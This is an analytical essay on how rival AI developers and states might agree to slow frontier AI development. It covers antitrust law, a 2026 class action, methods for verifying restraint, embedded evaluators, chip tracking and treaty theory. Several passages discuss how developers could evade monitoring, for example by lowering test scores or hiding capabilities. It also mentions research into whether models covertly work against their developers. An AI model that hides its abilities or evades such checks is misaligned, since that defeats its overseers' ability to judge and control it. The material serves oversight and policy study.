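An exemption from American antitrust law would not protect developers in Europe. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines how the EU's rules apply to cooperation on AI. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Joint safety research might meet these conditions. An agreement among all the leading companies to slow down would be less likely to meet them, because it would hold back technical progress and leave little competition over the most capable models.

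The EU has punished companies for an agreement about the pace of technology. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The companies had cooperated lawfully on other technical questions, so the case shows how legitimate talks between engineers can lead to an illegal agreement.

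### Buist v. Anthropic

When Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, he acknowledged the antitrust problem. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes him asking the government to mediate between the companies or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin its work on safety.

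On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's xAI is now known, in a federal court in northern California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

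Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They treat his request for a waiver as evidence that he knew coordination might be illegal, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

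An agreement can be public and unsigned. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose restrictions on other cinemas. The Supreme Court allowed the lower court to infer an agreement because the distributors knew that the plan involved all of them and then took part in it. The plaintiffs in *Buist* can argue that Amodei's essay worked the same way.

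But the distributors in that case had changed how they did business, whereas Musk, Altman and Hassabis had only endorsed a general idea. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows direct contact, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing on pace. To win damages, the plaintiffs must also show that they suffered a loss. Models kept improving quickly through November, so the companies' best defence may be that they have not slowed down.

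The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are false. They accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, which American law generally allows competitors to do together. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies. No ruling had been reported by early December. Even if the claim fails, developers have seen that a few supportive posts can lead to a lawsuit.

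### Would a pact protect the public or the incumbents?

The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for an exemption. At an event on 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He said they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He did not name Anthropic and was giving his personal opinion. Ferguson is not against all guidance on cooperation, since he voted in 2024 against withdrawing the old guidelines.

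Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. By early October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", a moat in business being an advantage that keeps competitors out. The exemption would allow much more than the waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay, and it would be easier to abuse.

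Some critics of the administration are just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own way to structure safety talks. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, dismissed the White House Accord because she considers self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure". ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that she wants Congress to regulate AI.

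A voluntary slowdown would by itself do little to protect its members from competition, because it binds only the companies that join. Newcomers and Chinese developers could keep working at full speed and catch up. The members would still save money by racing less, and the leader among them might keep its lead for longer.

Regulation can keep newcomers out much more effectively than an antitrust exemption can. If a safety rule costs every developer $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and half of revenue for a startup with sales of $100 million. Ferguson's objection is strongest when regulation is combined with an exemption, because the regulation could keep newcomers out while the exemption let the established companies relax. Applying expensive rules only to the most capable models would reduce this problem.

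The terms of an antitrust exemption could help distinguish slowdowns meant for safety from self-interested ones. An exemption could require developers to name a specific danger and set an end date, let any developer join, forbid talk of prices, and give an independent body the power to end the slowdown. A company that sincerely wanted time for safety work could accept these terms, while a cartel would have little use for the slowdown because it could not extend or control it.

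### Whether existing law is enough

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. Most rejected a formal exemption but thought government guidance would be useful. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that regulators could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition after *Professional Engineers*. The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many answered, so its survey is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

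Existing law is probably enough for sharing incident data, most joint testing and well-designed standards, and guidance could ease much of the remaining worry. But it is a poor basis for an agreement to delay releases or limit progress, because the courts' record on safety arguments is discouraging and a promise from the Justice Department would not prevent another suit like *Buist*.

Antitrust law only partly explains the lack of a slowdown, since any developer can legally slow down alone. The Just Security article, which supports an exemption, acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. An exemption would remove the legal cost t from the payoff table, but at h = 1 each developer would still gain by racing.

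A legal limit on every developer would deal with both problems, because companies would not need to make an agreement and could not lawfully exceed the limit. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation to an exemption, arguing that the major developers have already shown they lack the incentive to keep the public safe. However, President Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation and describes efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

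## How restraint could be checked

Under a legal limit or a private agreement, each developer would still wonder whether the others were complying. To trust a rival's promise to slow down, a developer or a government needs to know how much work the rival is putting into stronger models, how capable its best unreleased model is, and whether it is hiding other projects. It can learn little of this from the rival's public products, and it also has to learn of any breach soon enough to respond.

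| Measure | Who checks it | What the check can miss | Sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used to train one model | Auditor, from the developer's logs | Better algorithms, small experiments | A run passes the limit |
| Share of computing power used for capabilities research | Auditor, from the developer's logs | Mislabelled work, rented computers | Spot checks find capabilities work under another label |
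| Capability of the model | Developer or outside tester | Undeclared models, scores lowered on purpose | A score passes the limit |
| Conduct inside the company | Embedded evaluators | Work that staff keep from them | A critical report, or a sudden loss of access |
| Chips and data centres | Another state or an international body | Chips that inspectors don't know about | Undeclared sites, or chip records that don't match the declared work |

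### Limits on computing power

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model can be counted, and it depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they work and for how long. An auditor can compare the developer's reported count with chip logs and electricity bills. California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Counting training operations is a less reliable way to judge capability when algorithms improve quickly. In December 2026 Kaplan reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The strongest models may still have used more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*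 (2026). Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

Even the lower figure may not last. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and fall below the 10²⁵ threshold after about 15 months. Lowering the threshold to keep pace would require knowing how fast algorithms were improving, which developers usually keep secret.

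A limit on single training runs also doesn't cover the experiments that produce better algorithms. Dean and Larsen propose company-wide logs that would include these experiments. Each entry would give details such as a computing job's owner, chips, running time and data. AI classifiers and staff would sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects classed as other work, and an auditor would verify the disclosure.

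In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45. In this model, cutting the share from 64% to 15% would reduce the rate of progress by about half if labor stayed the same. The real effect could be larger, because AI now does much of the labor and needs chips too.

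Deciding what counts as capabilities research is the difficult part. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count too much work as capabilities research rather than too little. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but then the company could not use its remaining chips for safety research.

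If the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect from strong auditing means 6% of all computing power, a developer with a 15% cap could be using 21%, or two-fifths more than its cap. The auditor might also miss experiments the developer ran on someone else's computers.

### Measuring capability directly

Pachocki's proposal for common limits avoids some of these problems by measuring a model's pretraining loss (lower is better) instead of the effort behind the model. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, a developer that secretly continued for three months would make as much progress as it would have made in 21 months at the old rate.

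oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures from Kaplan's post that show how much loss misses by leaving out reinforcement learning:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is the more capable model. It could also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could spend the time finding better ways to train.

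Companies are also hard to compare because each measures loss with its own code. Outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall, but not the figures themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that differences in how models divide up text also change the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say a third party could build a shared test fairly easily.

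A developer might still cheat on a shared test. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to text containing a Z. An auditor would notice this trick, but catching a subtler one might require reading the training code and data, and training the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

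Larsen and colleagues also worry about what happens when a limit ends. If developers keep improving their algorithms without using them, a developer that breaks the agreement can quickly get to where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would help, and would prefer one that also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

An index that combines many tests would reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic adapted its index from one by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's index uses a statistical method to turn many test results into one score. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. An outsider would have to trust Anthropic's scores or rerun the tests.

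Good tests are also becoming scarce. Measuring a time horizon requires tasks that models fail about half the time, and somebody has to find out how long those tasks take a skilled person. At a time horizon of 27 hours, one attempt takes a person more than three working days. METR's November study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Once models pass nearly every test, their scores no longer show how much they have improved.

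Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking several measures together: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These would give earlier warning of a speed-up than a test of the finished model. But they depend on company records, so someone independent has to see them.

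### Embedded evaluators

Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to pace development. The evaluators would examine training as well as finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

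Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. The six-person team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require the team to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and Hugging Face as one of several organisations in early talks.

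OpenAI's pilot is narrower. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September, because OpenAI decides what each assessment needs. OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

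Outside reviewers can find errors in a developer's assessment of its own risks. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

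Giving evaluators more access does not always let them determine how fast a company is developing AI. In its October assessment of Anthropic's pace, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. If evaluators with that much access cannot measure a company's speed precisely, they could probably detect only large breaches of a limit on development speed.

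Evaluators could check specific claims more easily than general ones. A developer might claim, for example, that no training run since June had passed a certain size. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific claims, though about safety rather than restraint. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

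#### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside the staff. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and threatens enormous fines. Without that threat, he expects companies to capture their monitors. He compares such monitors to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

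Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the industry. If they earn a fifth of that, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are evaluating. American law partly addresses this problem in banking by making senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

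Karpf is right that a company can send a voluntary evaluator away. That matters most when evaluators are meant to protect the public, which has no other way to make the company change course. It matters less when rivals have agreed to limit their pace, because they can respond themselves. If one company expelled its evaluators halfway through the agreement, the others would have good reason to suspect a breach and could start racing. Evaluators of such an agreement need honesty and access more than the power to punish.

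Legal powers are not enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's review. The supervisors had the authority to make the bank fix the problems they had found, but did not do so in time. Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. This would answer part of Karpf's objection if the law also set penalties.

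### Chips and data centres

States that distrust one another may refuse to let foreign evaluators into their AI companies. They might accept checks on hardware more readily, because these need not reveal what a model can do. The largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Satellites can photograph the buildings that house these chips, showing their size and cooling equipment.

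In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to detect forbidden training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and developers would keep records showing which run had produced each fingerprint. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and governments would track chip sales to prevent secret stockpiling. If a developer used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, inspecting 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. This method works only for chips that inspectors know about and whose records nobody can erase.

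In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They concluded that states could eventually use these methods, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined cheating. In July 2026 the employees who signed the statement were still asking the US government to help develop such tools. States could probably use satellite images, sales records and site visits much sooner than tamper-proof chips.

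More efficient algorithms also make restraint harder to check, because they reduce the computation that training needs. Suppose a chip performs at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and training achieves 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days needs about 29,000 chips and, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, about 40 megawatts. If better algorithms cut the run to 10²⁵ operations, it would need about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, which would be much easier to hide among ordinary data centres.

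After Kaplan's report, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the figures really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. The plan in *AI 2040*, for instance, assumes that inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to be dangerous. The problem may be smaller at first, because whoever has the most chips can still do the most experiments, and a small hidden cluster does not come with Anthropic's algorithms. But if those algorithms spread during a long pause, smaller and smaller clusters would become dangerous.

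### Protecting secrets

Every check exposes something a rival would like to know. Anthropic treats details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Larsen and colleagues warn that a leak of new algorithms could speed up other developers. Stolen model weights would be worse, because the thief could run the model immediately.

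An evaluator can run tests on the developer's own machines, so the model weights don't have to leave them. It can also tell rivals only whether a company has kept within a limit, which would reduce the antitrust risk of passing commercial plans between competitors. Rivals would then have to rely on the evaluator's reputation. When a company removes evidence from a report, a second evaluator with the same access could check the conclusion without publishing anything secret. At a minimum, readers should know what has been left out. METR's agreement with Anthropic let METR disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information.

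Cryptography can help auditors detect altered records. Each day a developer could send an auditor a hash of its logs, a short string computed from the logs that would be different if they were changed. The hash reveals practically nothing about the contents. If rivals suspected cheating months later, the auditor could ask for the logs and check whether they still produced the same hash. A match would show that nobody had changed the logs since the hash was sent, but not that the original entries were true.

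METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which helps it compare them but also makes it an attractive target for spies. Giving each evaluator access to only part of a company would reduce the damage from a leak, but it would also make hidden work easier to miss.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

Suppose developers A and B are equally advanced and agree to work at half speed for a year. A secretly works at full speed from the first day. B keeps its promise until it finds out, and then switches to full speed too. Each month of secrecy gives A a lead of half a month's full-speed progress, and B cannot close the gap as long as A keeps working at full speed.

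The table uses the payoffs at h = 1 and spreads them evenly over the year. While the secret lasts, A receives payoffs at the rate for racing alone and B at the rate for pacing alone. After that, both receive the rate for mutual racing.

| Months until B finds out | A's lead in months | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
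| 9 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

If both kept the agreement, each would get 7, so A gains by cheating only if it can hide for more than six months. If both raced from the start, each would get 5, so by trusting A, B loses 0.25 for every month it is deceived. Suppose the lead also has lasting value, and each month of it gives A a further 0.5 at B's expense. A then gains by cheating if it can hide for more than about 3.4 months, and B's loss doubles. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* derives the same effect for hidden progress in general.

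Quick detection also reduces how much the developers need to trust each other. At h = 4, B must be 75% sure that A will hold back if A could race unnoticed all year. The required confidence falls to 60% if B would find out within six months, and to 20% if B would find out within one month.

Only some of the proposed checks are fast enough to catch a breach in time. If a company disclosed its computing power every two weeks, an auditor would probably notice a large breach within a month or two. METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report in May, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI lasts four months. Checks that take this long would be too slow, or nearly so, if a lead has lasting value. A three-month lead matters a great deal if American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

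Frequent checks also raise more false alarms. If each fortnightly check has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a breach, an honest developer has a 74% chance of at least one false report in a year. B should therefore investigate before it retaliates. At h = 1, B would lose about 0.1 by waiting two more weeks for an inspection if A was cheating, but it would lose 2 by starting a year-long race over a mistake.

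## Treaties between states

An agreement among American developers would leave Chinese developers free to work at full speed, so Amodei wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies stayed at full speed, a nine-month lead would last 18 months. The Americans would then have to speed up or fall behind. A longer slowdown needs China's cooperation, which only governments can arrange.

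Many people in both countries distrust the idea of a slowdown. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while China's leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares only days before it first raised the idea in June. Each side worries about a slowdown that restrains only itself. A treaty that bound both equally would address that worry if each could trust the other to keep it.

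States have no common authority above them either. A government can refuse to sign a treaty and can usually leave one it has signed, so a treaty, like a promise between companies, has to be self-enforcing.

### Why demanding treaties attract few members

Scott Barrett, who ran the Magdeburg experiment with Astrid Dannenberg, worked out much of the theory of self-enforcing treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In his model, a treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

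Suppose ten identical countries can each restrain their AI development. Each unit of restraint is worth 1 to every country, whichever country supplies it, and a country that supplies q units lowers its own payoff by q²/2. A country that considers only itself supplies one unit, because it would lose more than it gained by supplying more. If all ten do this, each gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, whereas each would get 100 − 50 = 50 if they all supplied ten units.

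Now let a treaty ask every member for d units. A country that leaves goes back to one unit. If the others carry on, it gains (d − 1)²/2:

| Units the treaty asks for | Each country's payoff if all ten comply | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 50 | 40.5 |

Compared with having no treaty, the treaty that requires ten units brings nearly five times the improvement of the one that requires two, but the incentive to leave it is 81 times as large.

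The remaining members could threaten to give up restraint if anyone left. Nobody would believe this threat under the three-unit treaty, because the other nine would get 23.5 each by carrying on and only 9.5 by giving up. Barrett assumes that members choose the level of restraint that is best for them as a group, so they do somewhat less when a member leaves, which is enough to hold a small group together. A member of a group of three gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, but a member of a group of four gets 14 by staying and 15.5 by leaving. Three is therefore the largest stable group, as it was for the firms in *The AI Layoff Trap*, and the average payoff rises only from 9.5 to 14.3.

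Barrett found that a treaty of this kind can attract many members only when it achieves little more than its members would have done without it. This is less discouraging for AI than it was for the climate, because nearly all the leading developers are in two countries, and a group of two is stable in the example. But a treaty between them is worthwhile only while no third country, and nobody with a good enough open-weight model, can replace them at the frontier.

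### Thresholds, trade and minimum membership

Barrett showed in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2013) that a known threshold for catastrophe turns the problem into one of coordination. It then resembles the assurance game between developers A and B. Suppose each country loses 20 if total restraint falls below 30 units, and a treaty asks all ten for three units each. A country that leaves still gains 2 from doing less, but it also triggers the catastrophe and loses 20. No country wants to leave, so negotiators only have to agree on the shares and convince each country that the others will do their part. If countries expect the treaty to fail, though, each goes back to one unit.

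That solution depends on knowing where the threshold is, as the Magdeburg experiment showed, and nobody knows this for AI.

Trade measures can have the same effect without a threshold. Suppose the members of the three-unit treaty stop trading with outsiders, and a country loses 0.5 for each trading partner it loses. If seven of the other nine countries have joined, the tenth loses 3.5 by staying out and 1 by joining. Joining saves it 2.5, more than the 2 it would gain by doing less. If only six others have joined, joining saves it 1.5, so it stays out. A treaty with eight or more members therefore grows until every country belongs, and one with seven or fewer loses members until none remain.

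Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty takes effect only after enough countries, such as eight, have ratified it, so no country suffers for ratifying early. But if the clause requires too many ratifications, any reluctant state can block the treaty. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states, several of which have refused, and it has still not taken effect.

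### Ozone and Kyoto

Two environmental treaties, agreed ten years apart, show how much these details matter.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Cut, and later end, the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Industrialised countries cut greenhouse gases to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012 |
| Takes effect after | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of world consumption | 55 ratifications, covering 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions |
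| Cost of staying out | Members may not trade in the chemicals with outsiders | None |
| Poorer countries | Ten more years to comply, and later a fund to pay their costs | No limits |
| Result | Every country joined, and use of the chemicals fell by about 99% | The United States never ratified, and Canada left |

The trade ban in the Montreal Protocol was credible because it also helped the members who imposed it. Without the ban, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold the chemicals back to members. Payments also mattered, since China and India joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to create the fund.

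The ozone treaty also addressed an easier problem. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports an official American estimate that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the country had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. Cutting greenhouse gases looked much less attractive to an American government, particularly when China had no limit on its emissions.

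Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. But the treaty had no penalty for leaving, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target. All 36 countries that took full part in the first period met their obligations, some by buying emission credits from others. The treaty failed because too few large emitters had obligations, and world emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

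AI resembles the ozone problem in that a few companies make the most advanced products and even fewer make the chips these need. As with the climate, though, restraint would require sacrifice, and neither Washington nor Beijing thinks it would gain by slowing down alone. Chips are the obvious subject for a trade measure, but the United States already restricts them for another purpose. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes new American limits in November on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries.

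A government cannot threaten a rival with a sanction it has already imposed. It could offer to lift the sanction if the rival joins a treaty, but Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates. The offer may also be becoming less valuable to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought China was many years behind.

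### What an AI treaty might require

The proposals differ a great deal in how much they ask of states:

| Proposal | Obligation | Trigger | Inspection | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | No large training runs, and no research towards superintelligence | In force from the start | Chip tracking, monitored data centres, whistleblowers | Sanctions, and in the last resort action to disable facilities |
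| Conditional AI safety treaty | Audits of the largest models, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | A failed audit | Network of national AI safety institutes | The network can halt development |
| Amodei's first level | No use of AI for a few plainly dangerous purposes, such as making biological weapons | In force from the start | Tests of what models will help with | Rivals may lift their own bans, which endangers the violator too |
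| Amodei's second level | Common tests for cyber and biological risks | Each release | Possibly a global standards body | Other countries can refuse the model |
| Amodei's third level | A speed limit on AI that improves itself | Models that can build their successors | Access to companies' internal research | Rivals speed up too |

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Owners would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s under supervision. A group at that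 limit could not break the ban quickly, because 16 H100s, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40% efficiency, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

Better algorithms would weaken this ban, as they would any limit on training operations. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research into such algorithms, which would require monitoring people as well as chips. In Barrett's terms this is a very demanding treaty, and a government that thought the danger small would have good reason to leave it. Governments that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would be much more likely to comply, since each would want to stop even if it could get away with continuing. MIRI admits that the political will does not yet exist.

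A conditional treaty requires less of states at the start. In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed one in which states agree in advance to audit models above a computing threshold and to pause development if the risk proves unacceptable. A state that thinks a pause will never be necessary can sign expecting to give up little, while one that expects a crisis gets a commitment to pause before it happens. Like a conditional promise between developers, the treaty could also bind the United States only once China had joined, and China only once the United States had.

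A treaty is weakest when a state's model fails an audit. That state will probably be in the lead and have the most to lose from stopping, and it can dispute the result. An audit that measures a known danger is harder to dispute than one that estimates the chance of losing control. States could agree on the tests and pass marks before anyone knows whose model will fail.

ABC News lists the levels of agreement in Amodei's September essay, from the most feasible to the hardest. The first would require governments to give up almost nothing they want to keep, since neither gains if a terrorist gets help with a pathogen. However, a government could still secretly break such an agreement. The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Governments would give up more by agreeing to common testing, because a tester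 might learn how a model works.

Amodei argues that a speed limit gives up "relatively little strategic advantage" while potentially improving safety a great deal. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side able to deter the other. Satellites could check those caps by counting missile silos, but they can't detect an improvement in an algorithm. The missile treaties also had loopholes. The first, in 1972, froze the number of launchers but did not limit the warheads on each missile, so both sides added warheads. A speed limit on one kind of AI research could similarly push work into another, as Kaplan fears a limit on pretraining loss would.

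### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain one another without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival build an AI that could dominate it. It could begin by secretly spoiling a training run, move on to cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply, and bomb the building if those failed. Each state would expect this and hold back from building such an AI. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the world fairly well.

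The threat of sabotage avoids Barrett's problem, because it can deter a state that hasn't joined any agreement. The threat doesn't have to be certain to work, either. Suppose the payoff table for developers A and B described two states at h = 1, and sabotage cut the payoff for racing alone from 9 to 2. A 29% chance of sabotage would then be enough to make mutual pacing an equilibrium.

Most critics question whether states could identify the projects they were supposed to attack, an objection Jason Ross Arnold makes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, while an AI project can come close to a breakthrough without looking any different from outside. If one project in 50 were dangerous, and a spy agency correctly flagged 80% of dangerous projects and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, about three-quarters of the flagged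 projects would be harmless. A state that attacked every flagged project would mostly start needless conflicts, but waiting for certainty might mean acting too late.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also dispute the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, so both sides are safest if neither attacks. Sabotage is useful only if it comes first, which rewards striking early. The target may respond with force, and may also scatter or bury its computers, making the next project harder to find.

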